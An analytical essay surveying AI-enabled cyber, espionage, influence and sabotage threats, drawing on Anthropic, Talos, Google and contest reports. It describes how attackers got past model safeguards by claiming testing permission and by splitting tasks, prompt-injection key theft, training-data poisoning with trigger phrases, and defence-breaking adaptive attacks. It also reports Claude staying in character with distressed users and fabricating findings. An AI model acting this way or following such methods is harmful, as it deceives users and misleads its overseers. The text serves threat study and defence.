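AI companies can see some of what victims can't, because they have the criminals' conversations with the models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts Anthropic banned in that period, chosen because there was enough detail to work out what each user had done.

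They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques attackers use against computer systems. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of them used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered.

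Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat that the user seems to pose, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential damage. Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, so the total is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues add them so that they notice cases where one factor is missing. Their example is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding tool and accidentally creates an exploit that can spread by itself. This user has no harmful intent and so isn't an adversary, but the model still produced something dangerous.

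So the score measures how concerned Anthropic should be about an account. Guru and colleagues state that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. That may be true, but the sample is weak evidence for it. As the researchers acknowledge, better detection may have contributed to the rise. The scores also draw on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so improving the classifiers could change the scores even if the criminals did nothing new. Someone who works inside a victim's network for hours also leaves more detail than someone who asks for one phishing email. If investigators spent more time on the serious cases in the second half, the average account in the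 sample would look more dangerous.

The study also says that a growing number of criminals use AI in this way. That is probably true, but the study's sample can't show it because investigators picked the sample for its detail.

The techniques changed less than the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Observations of account discovery, in which an attacker looks for the user accounts on a system, rose by 8.9%, while observations of phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits a modest shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out. The shift matters because the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

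Surprisingly, users' technical skill was only weakly related to their risk scores. Guru and colleagues removed their rating of each user's technical sophistication from the risk score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and then correlated it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means that skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques also correlated only weakly with risk, at 0.27. An espionage campaign known as GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

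The way accounts were selected for the sample could have weakened the link with skill. Unskilled users who asked for nothing very alarming may never have been investigated, and highly skilled users may have hidden well enough to avoid a ban. The study probably includes too few of both, and including more of them would have strengthened the correlation.

### Stealing access to AI

A program that uses a commercial AI model usually sends an API key, a string of characters the provider uses to identify which account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the account holder's expense.

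In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes several criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems that held the records of tens of millions of passengers. One claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, from two of the companies they were extorting.

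During several break-ins, the attackers also took the victims' AI keys. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that they broke into. One affiliate used the same access to keep building an online shop for stolen payment cards that was disguised as a French police website.

A Russian-speaking criminal operation that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked AI companies directly. It had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial platforms, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data it took from one victim. It then used prompt injection to extract keys for several AI providers from an AI vendor's automated testing system. GTG-50020 began using the stolen keys to run its own attacks, and tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It hoped to reach an unreleased version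 of Claude, but Anthropic says every attempt failed.

Stolen keys are attractive for three reasons, which Anthropic labels loot, compute and cover. The thief can sell them in an established market. The thief can also use them to run attacks and leave the owner with the bill, which matters when dozens of AI agents are working around the clock. To the provider, the attack appears to come from a legitimate customer. If the provider bans the account, it cuts off the victim, while the thief can move on to another key.

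Because criminals can use stolen keys, counting accounts is a poor way to count criminals. One thief with five stolen keys could look like five attackers, and a banned account may belong to a victim who left a key in a public file.

Other thieves trick people into handing over their accounts instead of breaking in. These schemes rely on people wanting AI, and the criminals don't need to use it themselves. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but gave customers a different model, along with software that stole their Anthropic logins, which the group then sold to other resellers. *Malicious Commands*, from Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, independently describes similar bait. Advertisements led to convincing copies of Anthropic's pages, where visitors who followed the installation instructions installed malware. An earlier campaign ran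 around 400 advertisements for a fake ChatGPT browser.

Anthropic stresses that the keys in the ShinyHunters and GTG-50020 cases came from its customers' systems and that nobody broke into its own. It also advises people to buy AI only through authorised channels. Both statements serve Anthropic's interests, because it sells AI through those channels. The advice is still sensible, but outsiders would have trouble checking the first statement, because Anthropic doesn't name the customers.

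### The dating apps

The criminals described so far mostly used models behind the scenes, but in the case Anthropic calls GTG-15001, the model talked to the victims. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as entirely human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 per person. Users had a quota of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio earned more the longer they kept talking.

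About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid by the message or video call. They did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on camera. A suspicious user who wanted to see a match on video could therefore get a call from a real person, which would settle most people's doubts. The system also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

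The studio had to deceive the app stores too. Apple and Google review apps before offering them to the public, and the studio's apps contained an interface that switched on only during the review. Until the review was over, the apps could also hide the page that sent payments to outside processors. The studio varied the code from one app to the next so that the stores wouldn't notice they all came from the same source.

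Deceiving Claude took less effort. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation showed that the user was paying to meet a human. In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, but still stayed in character.

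The figure of 25,000 counts people who talked to a persona, some of whom may never have paid anything. OpenAI has published a smaller number that better reflects actual harm. It found a group using ChatGPT to promote a fake dating service to Indonesian men and then press them for large payments. OpenAI thought the group had probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026).

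Some outside evidence suggests that scams like these are spreading. Graphika's *Fauxmantic Overtures* examined a network of dating sites that directed users to a smaller set of scam sites. It found that romance scammers, who used to steal photographs or impersonate celebrities, were increasingly using AI to invent detailed personas. The pictures were convincing at a glance but often had flaws that a careful viewer could spot.

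### Does skill still matter?

Anthropic concludes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It says AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals, so investigators can no longer rely on an attack's sophistication to identify who was behind it.

Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, reached a very different conclusion a month earlier. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed logs that AI coding tools store on users' computers. Criminals had accidentally exposed these logs online (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). The logs record what the criminals typed, so they are better evidence of what criminals know than the finished malware would be.

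Biasini found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Novices could make malicious programs that worked, but the programs did little and the novices couldn't improve them. Advanced users got the same kinds of models to produce sophisticated and complex software.

These two findings can both be true. Suppose AI raises the damage a novice can do from 1 to 5 on some scale, and the damage an expert can do from 5 to 20. An investigator who saw damage of 5 used to know that an expert had caused it, and now can't be sure, so sophistication has become a worse clue, as Anthropic says. But skill still determines who can reach 20, as Talos says, so an investigator who sees damage of 20 can still be fairly confident that a novice didn't cause it.

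Anthropic is also partly talking about resources. Unlike a lone criminal, a state agency can employ a team of specialists. If one person with AI agents can now do the work of a team, an attack that looks like the work of a state may come from an individual, though that individual still has to be capable.

The heading goes further, though, and the two companies disagree on that point. Anthropic's cases aren't very good evidence for the heading's claim. The best support is that the ShinyHunters affiliates often seemed not to understand the systems they were robbing and left the details to the AI. But one of them had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, searched them automatically for credentials that developers had left inside, and sorted the results into more than a hundred categories. A beginner would be unlikely to do this. The same person also left a server's address and several passwords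 exposed, so a single label like "sophisticated" may not describe anybody very well.

The correlation of 0.28 doesn't settle the question either. It compares skill with the rest of a score for how worrying an account is, which includes how much the model contributed. An expert who needed little help might score low on that part and still do more damage than a novice who needed a lot. Talos, by contrast, looked at what people managed to build.

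Neither study measures uplift, meaning how much more harm someone can do with AI than without it, because both companies watched only people who had the model. To measure uplift, researchers would need to compare people of similar skill attacking similar targets, some with the model and some without.

Both also saw a skewed selection of criminals. Anthropic had the ones it caught, and Talos had the ones careless enough to leave their logs exposed. Talos's method may also partly explain why, as Axios reports, the hackers mostly used closed models, which companies run on their own servers. The logs came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which mainly connect to those models, so a criminal running a private model at home would have been less likely to turn up.

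The two companies have different commercial interests. Anthropic benefits if its models seem powerful and its investigators seem vigilant. Cisco sells security products, which are easier to sell if the AI companies' own safeguards don't work. Biasini did find that these safeguards gave little protection. Criminals mostly got what they wanted without a clever jailbreak, often by telling the model they were allowed to do it.

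Anthropic's own report makes that finding more credible, because the company has every reason to present its safeguards well and still admits to similar failures. In one, a dating persona kept flirting with people who said they were seriously ill. Refusals can also come too late. In one of Talos's logs, a model objected when someone was running attacks to knock websites offline, but only after it had helped to build the tools.

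## What do states, saboteurs and propagandists want from machine-learning systems?

The spammer in the 2004 experiment gave up on a message once disguising it cost more than delivering it was worth. Most criminals have a similar limit, so a defender can often deter them by making the crime more expensive. That works less well on a government seeking another country's military secrets, because nobody expects the secrets to turn a profit. A government can also wait months for an opportunity, and it can use contractors so that it can deny involvement if they get caught.

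People who don't work for a government may also have goals that make no money. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who used Claude in spring 2026 to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacker worked alone, relied entirely on stolen API keys for a month, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The main product was an anonymously hosted search engine where anyone could look up people connected with a political movement by name. The hacker also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

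Now that one person can do this, Anthropic argues, states differ from other attackers mainly in their intent rather than their sophistication. Investigators can see an attack, but they have to infer the intent, usually from what the attacker took and what happened to it afterwards.

### Espionage

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. This campaign scored the maximum of 100 in the study of banned accounts.

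The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and gave them to many copies of the model. The operators also got Claude's help by claiming to work for security firms that had permission to test a client's defences.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote and tested the code to exploit them, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators picked the targets. They also had to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to get further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. In one typical break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person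 for two to ten minutes.

These figures understate the operators' role, since they made nearly every decision about whom to target and what to steal in those few minutes. They also had to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

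There is some evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term use. An extortionist eventually has to tell the victim about the break-in to get paid, whereas a spy wants the victim never to find out.

A Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 automated more of the routine. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. It stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its parts. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used what it learned there to single out guests connected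 with Ukraine, which is more trouble than most criminals would take to read one official's messages.

GTG-20006's AI agents checked whether security products had started to detect its malware. When one had, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. This automated what spammers do when they rework messages to get past a filter. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise a tool, because attackers then had to write another. Now, Anthropic says, capable attackers can "at least in theory" replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. Other automated jobs renewed stolen access and collected victims' files on a schedule. People still chose each target and stepped in to improve the workflows.

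On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attack with even less human involvement. Google's analysts believe that Russian-speaking hackers ran it and that it was the first in which no human took part in any stage of the intrusion. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers' system watches for security fixes to widely used software, infers what flaw each fix repairs, then writes and launches an attack. People still had to build the system and give it keys to AI models before the intrusion.

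It isn't clear that this was espionage. Google named no group or state, and its attribution rests on Russian-language comments in the code, which either a criminal or a spy could have written. The apparent victims were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto also reports that the tools gain speed by giving up stealth and leave many traces, which suits someone who wants many victims quickly better than someone who wants to read a ministry's email undetected for a year. Google's report also mentions a China-linked group that was building an automated framework, probably for espionage.

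Spies may keep people involved in break-ins even when software could do the work alone. An attack on the wrong ministry could cause a diplomatic crisis, and a state that wants to deny involvement can't blame its software. In the cases Anthropic investigated, people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, and a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

### Nine influence operations

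An influence operation is an attempt to manipulate public debate covertly, usually by hiding who is behind it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes nine operations that used Claude, and rates eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread.

Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed the scale because researchers can rarely find out whether propaganda changed anyone's mind, but can see where it went. It has six categories:

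1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches either one community on several platforms or several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

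| Who ran the operation, according to Anthropic | Main audience | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian coordinator working through a radio station | Central African Republic | 4 |
| Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Iran and abroad | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh, promoting the Awami League party | Rural Bangladesh | 3 |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | UN bodies, European politicians, social media | 3 |
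| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Six continents | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | Malaysian voters | 2 |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | 2 |
| One person in Kenya | Kenyan social media | 1 |
| Four people producing material for Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and worldwide | Not rated |

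Only four of the nine served a state, as far as Anthropic could tell. Two were businesses that sold influence to clients, and the Kenyan operator used the same template to promote politicians and shops.

Anthropic's report counts far more published articles for LKM's operation than for any of the other eight. The operation used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles. Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Most of the articles drew little visible reaction from real people, so Anthropic put the operation in Category Two.

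In the Central African operation, one person in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo. The station broadcast it daily on FM, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. According to investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017, so its Russian backers could reach listeners years before they had a chatbot to write the scripts.

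Both operations could produce articles with very little effort using Claude, but LKM still had to find readers. The radio station already had listeners, who had no particular reason to think a Russian had written the news. LKM probably wouldn't have gained much from several thousand more articles, but a regular slot on a real station might have helped it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to LKM, because Anthropic says it disrupted the network before it could build an audience. The radio operation also had an advantage on the scale, since a broadcaster is already outside social media. Category Four means that the material reached mainstream media, but Anthropic gives no listening figures, and nobody knows how many people believed what they heard. Even established outlets don't guarantee a large audience. One post Claude wrote for the Telegram channel of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state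 outlet, got about 2,000 views.

The Turkish company ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, and its dashboard also let the user set how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive. One request was for a million views for Malaysia's prime minister. The inflated numbers may deceive the paying client as well as voters.

The Breakout Scale works best for propaganda that needs a wide audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it misses operations that can succeed without one, such as by building relationships with individuals. In the MEK-linked operation, for example, the operators had Claude read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, copy the activist's style, and talk politics with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know. They also compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories.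 The operation rates only Category Two on the scale, but a person in Tehran who speaks frankly to an impostor could be in far more danger than someone who reads a fake article.

The operator linked to the Emirates also cared about a small audience, and used Claude to write testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, making sure that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic's summary of trends refers to testimony delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case Anthropic says it can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. If diplomats did hear it, a few dozen of them might have been enough.

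### Writing for the chatbots

Other propagandists try to influence what chatbots tell people. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Ridl's *Informational policy* recounts an investigation by the American Sunlight Project, which found that the sites put out about three million articles a year and had almost no genuine traffic. One site had fewer than a thousand visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The investigators concluded that the network was writing for machines, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

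Pravda pages could influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. The chatbot may find one when it searches the web to answer a question, or a developer may include them in the text used to train the model. The first is easier to fix, because the company can block the site. In the second case, the pages have already affected the model's parameters, and nobody can simply delete that effect.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33.55% of the time and gave no real answer another 18.22%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

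A study that October got a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

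Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Almost all the citations appeared in answers to prompts about very specific claims, such as details of supposed biological laboratories, that were published on Pravda sites and hardly anywhere else. If grooming had worked, they reason, the sites would also have been cited in answers to broader questions.

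That is good evidence that the network hadn't changed how chatbots discuss Ukraine in general, but weaker evidence against manipulation, because both explanations can be true. Someone who invents a story about a laboratory creates a topic that no reliable source has covered and supplies the only pages about it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, also blamed data voids that autumn, but its headline figure was higher. It asked four chatbots more than 300 questions in five languages, and about one answer in five contained Russian propaganda, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025). That definition of propaganda was broad, since the institute's report, as quoted in Stephens' *Chatbots Are Pushing Sanctioned Russian Propaganda*, counts citations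 of Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sites, and a chatbot may cite a source without endorsing it. Biased and malicious questions produced more of these citations.

The 2026 results also vary. In July the think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by one sanctioned Russian organisation. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

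The largest study, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), appeared in December. It describes a system that automatically generates questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the share was lower still for questions based on ordinary news. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

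These percentages don't show a trend, because each team asked different questions and counted different things. A team that starts from a list of successful falsehoods should expect a higher rate than one that samples widely. The studies even disagree about Google's Gemini. Greene and Shapiro found that it didn't cite Kremlin domains, while Nilsson-Julien (2026) had reported in July that it was among the models citing an outlet under EU sanctions. The studies may have used different lists of sites, or Gemini may have changed. For someone asking an ordinary question about the war, the December study is the best guide, and it found a fairly small risk.

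None of these audits can show what is in a model's training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked at Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks this "will almost certainly skew" future answers on matters that interest Russia.

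The group's own tests make that less certain. The group gave an older Meta model the openings of known articles to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, and the archive had copied that article at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, perhaps because Meta had filtered them out. Most of the Pravda material was too recent for this model, so the test couldn't cover it. A Chinese network's pages needed a browser to load their text, so the archive's crawler mostly saved empty pages.

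### Sabotage with 250 documents

A propagandist needs a model to give a particular answer, but a saboteur may only need it to stop working. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poisoned text it would take to make a model stop working. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

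The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. Each poisoned document began with normal writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random words and fragments. The researchers wanted to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

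A hundred poisoned documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no real difference. The 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Anyone can write 250 web pages, so the hard part for an attacker is getting a developer to train on them.

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and it is easy to measure. The researchers left open whether a fixed number of documents would also be enough to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training, and whether the result holds for much larger models. The experiment does not support DFRLab's description of the models it used as very large and highly capable. The Meta model in DFRLab's own tests was about 30 times the size of the largest model in the experiment.

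Even 40,000 Pravda articles may not be enough to poison a model. The trigger phrase hardly appeared outside the poisoned documents, so the model had almost nothing else to learn from. Pravda's articles about the war in Ukraine have to compete with an enormous number of other documents. An invented story about an obscure laboratory is more like the trigger phrase, because nobody else has written about it. If poisoning by propaganda does work, it will probably work first on stories like that, where Alyukov and colleagues found most of the citations.

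The same technique can serve as protest, when artists poison their own pictures to punish companies that train on them without asking.

### The insider

Insiders are people whose jobs give them legitimate access to a system, and they become adversaries when they deliberately use that access against the organisation that granted it. They don't have to rely on a crawler to pick up pages they have planted. A defence that only checks who is allowed in won't stop them, because they are authorised to have access.

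In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Rumours had spread online that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products were unaffected. It then sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The following month, a paper with the former intern as lead author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS.

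The accusations come from ByteDance, which had reasons to play down the damage in public and to claim a substantial sum in court. If they are accurate, the case shows why insiders are difficult to plan for. Stricter tests of skill wouldn't have kept this person out, and a researcher who couldn't change training code would be of little use. Sabotage can also look like an ordinary failure, because training runs often fail for innocent reasons. An employer can guard against both sabotage and honest mistakes by requiring a second person to approve important changes and by keeping records that no single employee can alter.

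A state can also try to recruit insiders. Anthropic banned an operator who had used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator used Claude to turn messages from more than a hundred WhatsApp groups into profiles of people who might be vulnerable because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Claude then drafted approaches in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived for the operator, who spoke no Arabic. The operator offered some of these people money for reports. The targets in this case were people near soldiers, but the same method could be used to recruit an engineer at an AI company who is in debt.

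## Do red teams count as adversaries, and do they predict real ones?

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf, unlike an insider who uses authorised access to sabotage a training run. The name comes from war games, in which some officers play the enemy to test the others' plans. In American exercises during the Cold War, the red side usually stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security borrowed the idea. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a red team in that field is a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's security.

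AI researchers use the term "red team" more loosely. Their red teams test for biased or hateful answers as well as break-ins, and Longpre and colleagues apply the term to outsiders who may not have the owner's consent. "White hat" is a better name for those outsiders, since it covers anyone who looks for weaknesses in good faith and reports them, with or without a contract.

### From scope to repair

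Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works.

A red-team exercise starts with a decision about which system the testers will attack and what kinds of harm they will look for. Microsoft's testers prefer to start with the harm and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The same model therefore needs different tests when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write a novel. The system's owner also has to authorise the attack, and normally limits what the testers may touch.

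The testers then choose someone to imitate. If the product is an assistant that summarises email, a tester might play a scammer who sends the user a message with hidden instructions telling the assistant to display a malicious link. The testers try this by hand or use software that generates many versions of an attack. They also repeat their attempts, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias by sending each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in the pictures by hand.

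Someone then has to grade the results. Another AI model can usually detect hate speech in an answer, but Microsoft brought in specialists to judge answers in fields that its testers didn't know well enough. The red team's report describes the weakness, what an attacker could do with it and how to reproduce the attack. A different team at Microsoft then fixes the weakness. The company repeated the attacks and repairs several times for its Phi-3 models, because a repair can create a new weakness.

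A tester doesn't have to imitate someone hostile. Microsoft's testers have played users who were grieving or thinking about harming themselves, and have also played an ordinary customer who wanted a picture of a secretary talking to a boss. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a harmful answer is probably worse when the user wasn't trying to get one. They add that most safety research overlooks these failures because it assumes an attacker.

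### Whose side is the tester on?

Red teams act deliberately and adapt when a defence blocks them, as real attackers do. They aren't the owner's adversaries, because the owner wants to hear about a weakness before someone else uses it. But they can behave exactly as an attacker would, and someone reading a log of the attack may not be able to tell which of them made it.

Criminals and spies take advantage of this by claiming to have permission, as the GTG-1002 operators and the hackers in the Talos logs did. A model usually can't check whether a contract exists.

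Whether someone is an adversary depends on their purpose, not on whether they have permission. A tester under contract who sells a flaw to a criminal before reporting it is still an adversary. A stranger who finds the same flaw, does no damage and reports it is not an adversary, though the stranger may have broken the law.

Even honest testers and owners can want somewhat different things. A company about to launch a product may prefer a reassuring report, and it chooses whom to hire. A red team that avoids awkward findings poses no threat to the owner, but it doesn't protect users. Feffer and Sinha (2024) think red teaming can be valuable, but argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

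### 1.8 million attempts

Gray Swan AI, a company that runs contests in attacking AI models, held one with the UK government's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design and results. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models from eight developers without knowing which model they were facing. Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could take actions with tools, though the tools were simulated.

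The contest had 44 scenarios, each with rules the agent was supposed to follow. In one, the contestant had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun, even though it had information showing that its user was 14. An AI judge graded the attempts, and government experts heard appeals. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes, for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to succeed.

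Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, which is 3.4% of attempts. The organisers give a rate of 12.7% because they divide by sessions, and a session could include several attempts. The rate depended heavily on where the contestant put the attack:

| What the agent did | Attack typed into the chat | Attack hidden in material the agent read |
|---|---|---|
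| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Took on a forbidden goal | 7.0% | No figure |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Hidden attacks worked almost five times as often overall, and nearly nine times as often when the aim was to make the agent take an action. This is worrying for ordinary users, who are usually the victims. But a real attacker would also have to get someone's agent to read the text, which the contest scenarios arranged for contestants.

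Even with a success rate of 3.4%, repeated attempts make at least one success likely. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 20 attempts would give about even odds of at least one success, and 100 would give about 97%. Real attempts aren't independent, because some contestants are better than others and some scenarios are easier. Still, contestants averaged roughly 900 attempts each, and together they got every model to break its rules on every type of behaviour tested.

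The researchers then selected 4,700 attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. With one try per behaviour, the models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten tries, the figure approached 100% for most models. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the test shows what someone could do by copying good attackers rather than starting from nothing.

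The models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates aren't a reliable estimate of how often models fail now. More capable models weren't consistently harder to break, so greater capability alone is no reason to expect newer ones to be safe. Developers may have since improved their defences in other ways.

### Twelve defences

The contest tested models, whereas *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the inventors had reported that almost no attacks got through. But researchers in this field often test with a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program not adapted to the defence.

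Nasr and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each defence. Their programs proposed attacks, scored how well each worked and used the scores to produce better ones. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. They broke all 12 defences, fully or substantially, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

A standard set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that try to keep a model focused on what its user asked for, while an adaptive program succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human contestants also found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. A third defence, meant to stop jailbreaks, failed 96% of the time against one adaptive program and 98% of the time against another.

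These results show that a defence's success against old attacks was almost useless for predicting how it would do against someone who had studied it. The percentages don't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept the test each inventor had used. They also attacked each defence separately, whereas a company can use several together, and they allowed themselves a lot of computing power.

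### Do testers resemble attackers?

In some ways testers are more dangerous than most real attackers. The 2025 contestants had a month, instant feedback and a prize for being first, which rewarded trying something new. They could also fail hundreds of times without being banned. A criminal who wants a phishing email has little reason to invent a new attack if an ordinary request works, as it often seems to, judging by the Talos logs.

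Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple methods often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. They report that hand-written jailbreaks spread much more widely on online forums than the strings of odd characters that attack programs produce, even though researchers have studied those strings a lot. A company that wants to predict next month's likely attacks should test the simple methods first.

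In other ways, testers are less dangerous than real attackers. They stay within scope, so they may not be allowed to trick an employee or attack a supplier, and they normally stop once they have proved that a weakness exists. A thief would go on to use the weakness, and may find that it leads to a much larger one or that it is worthless. A contest that counts broken rules doesn't show which of these would happen.

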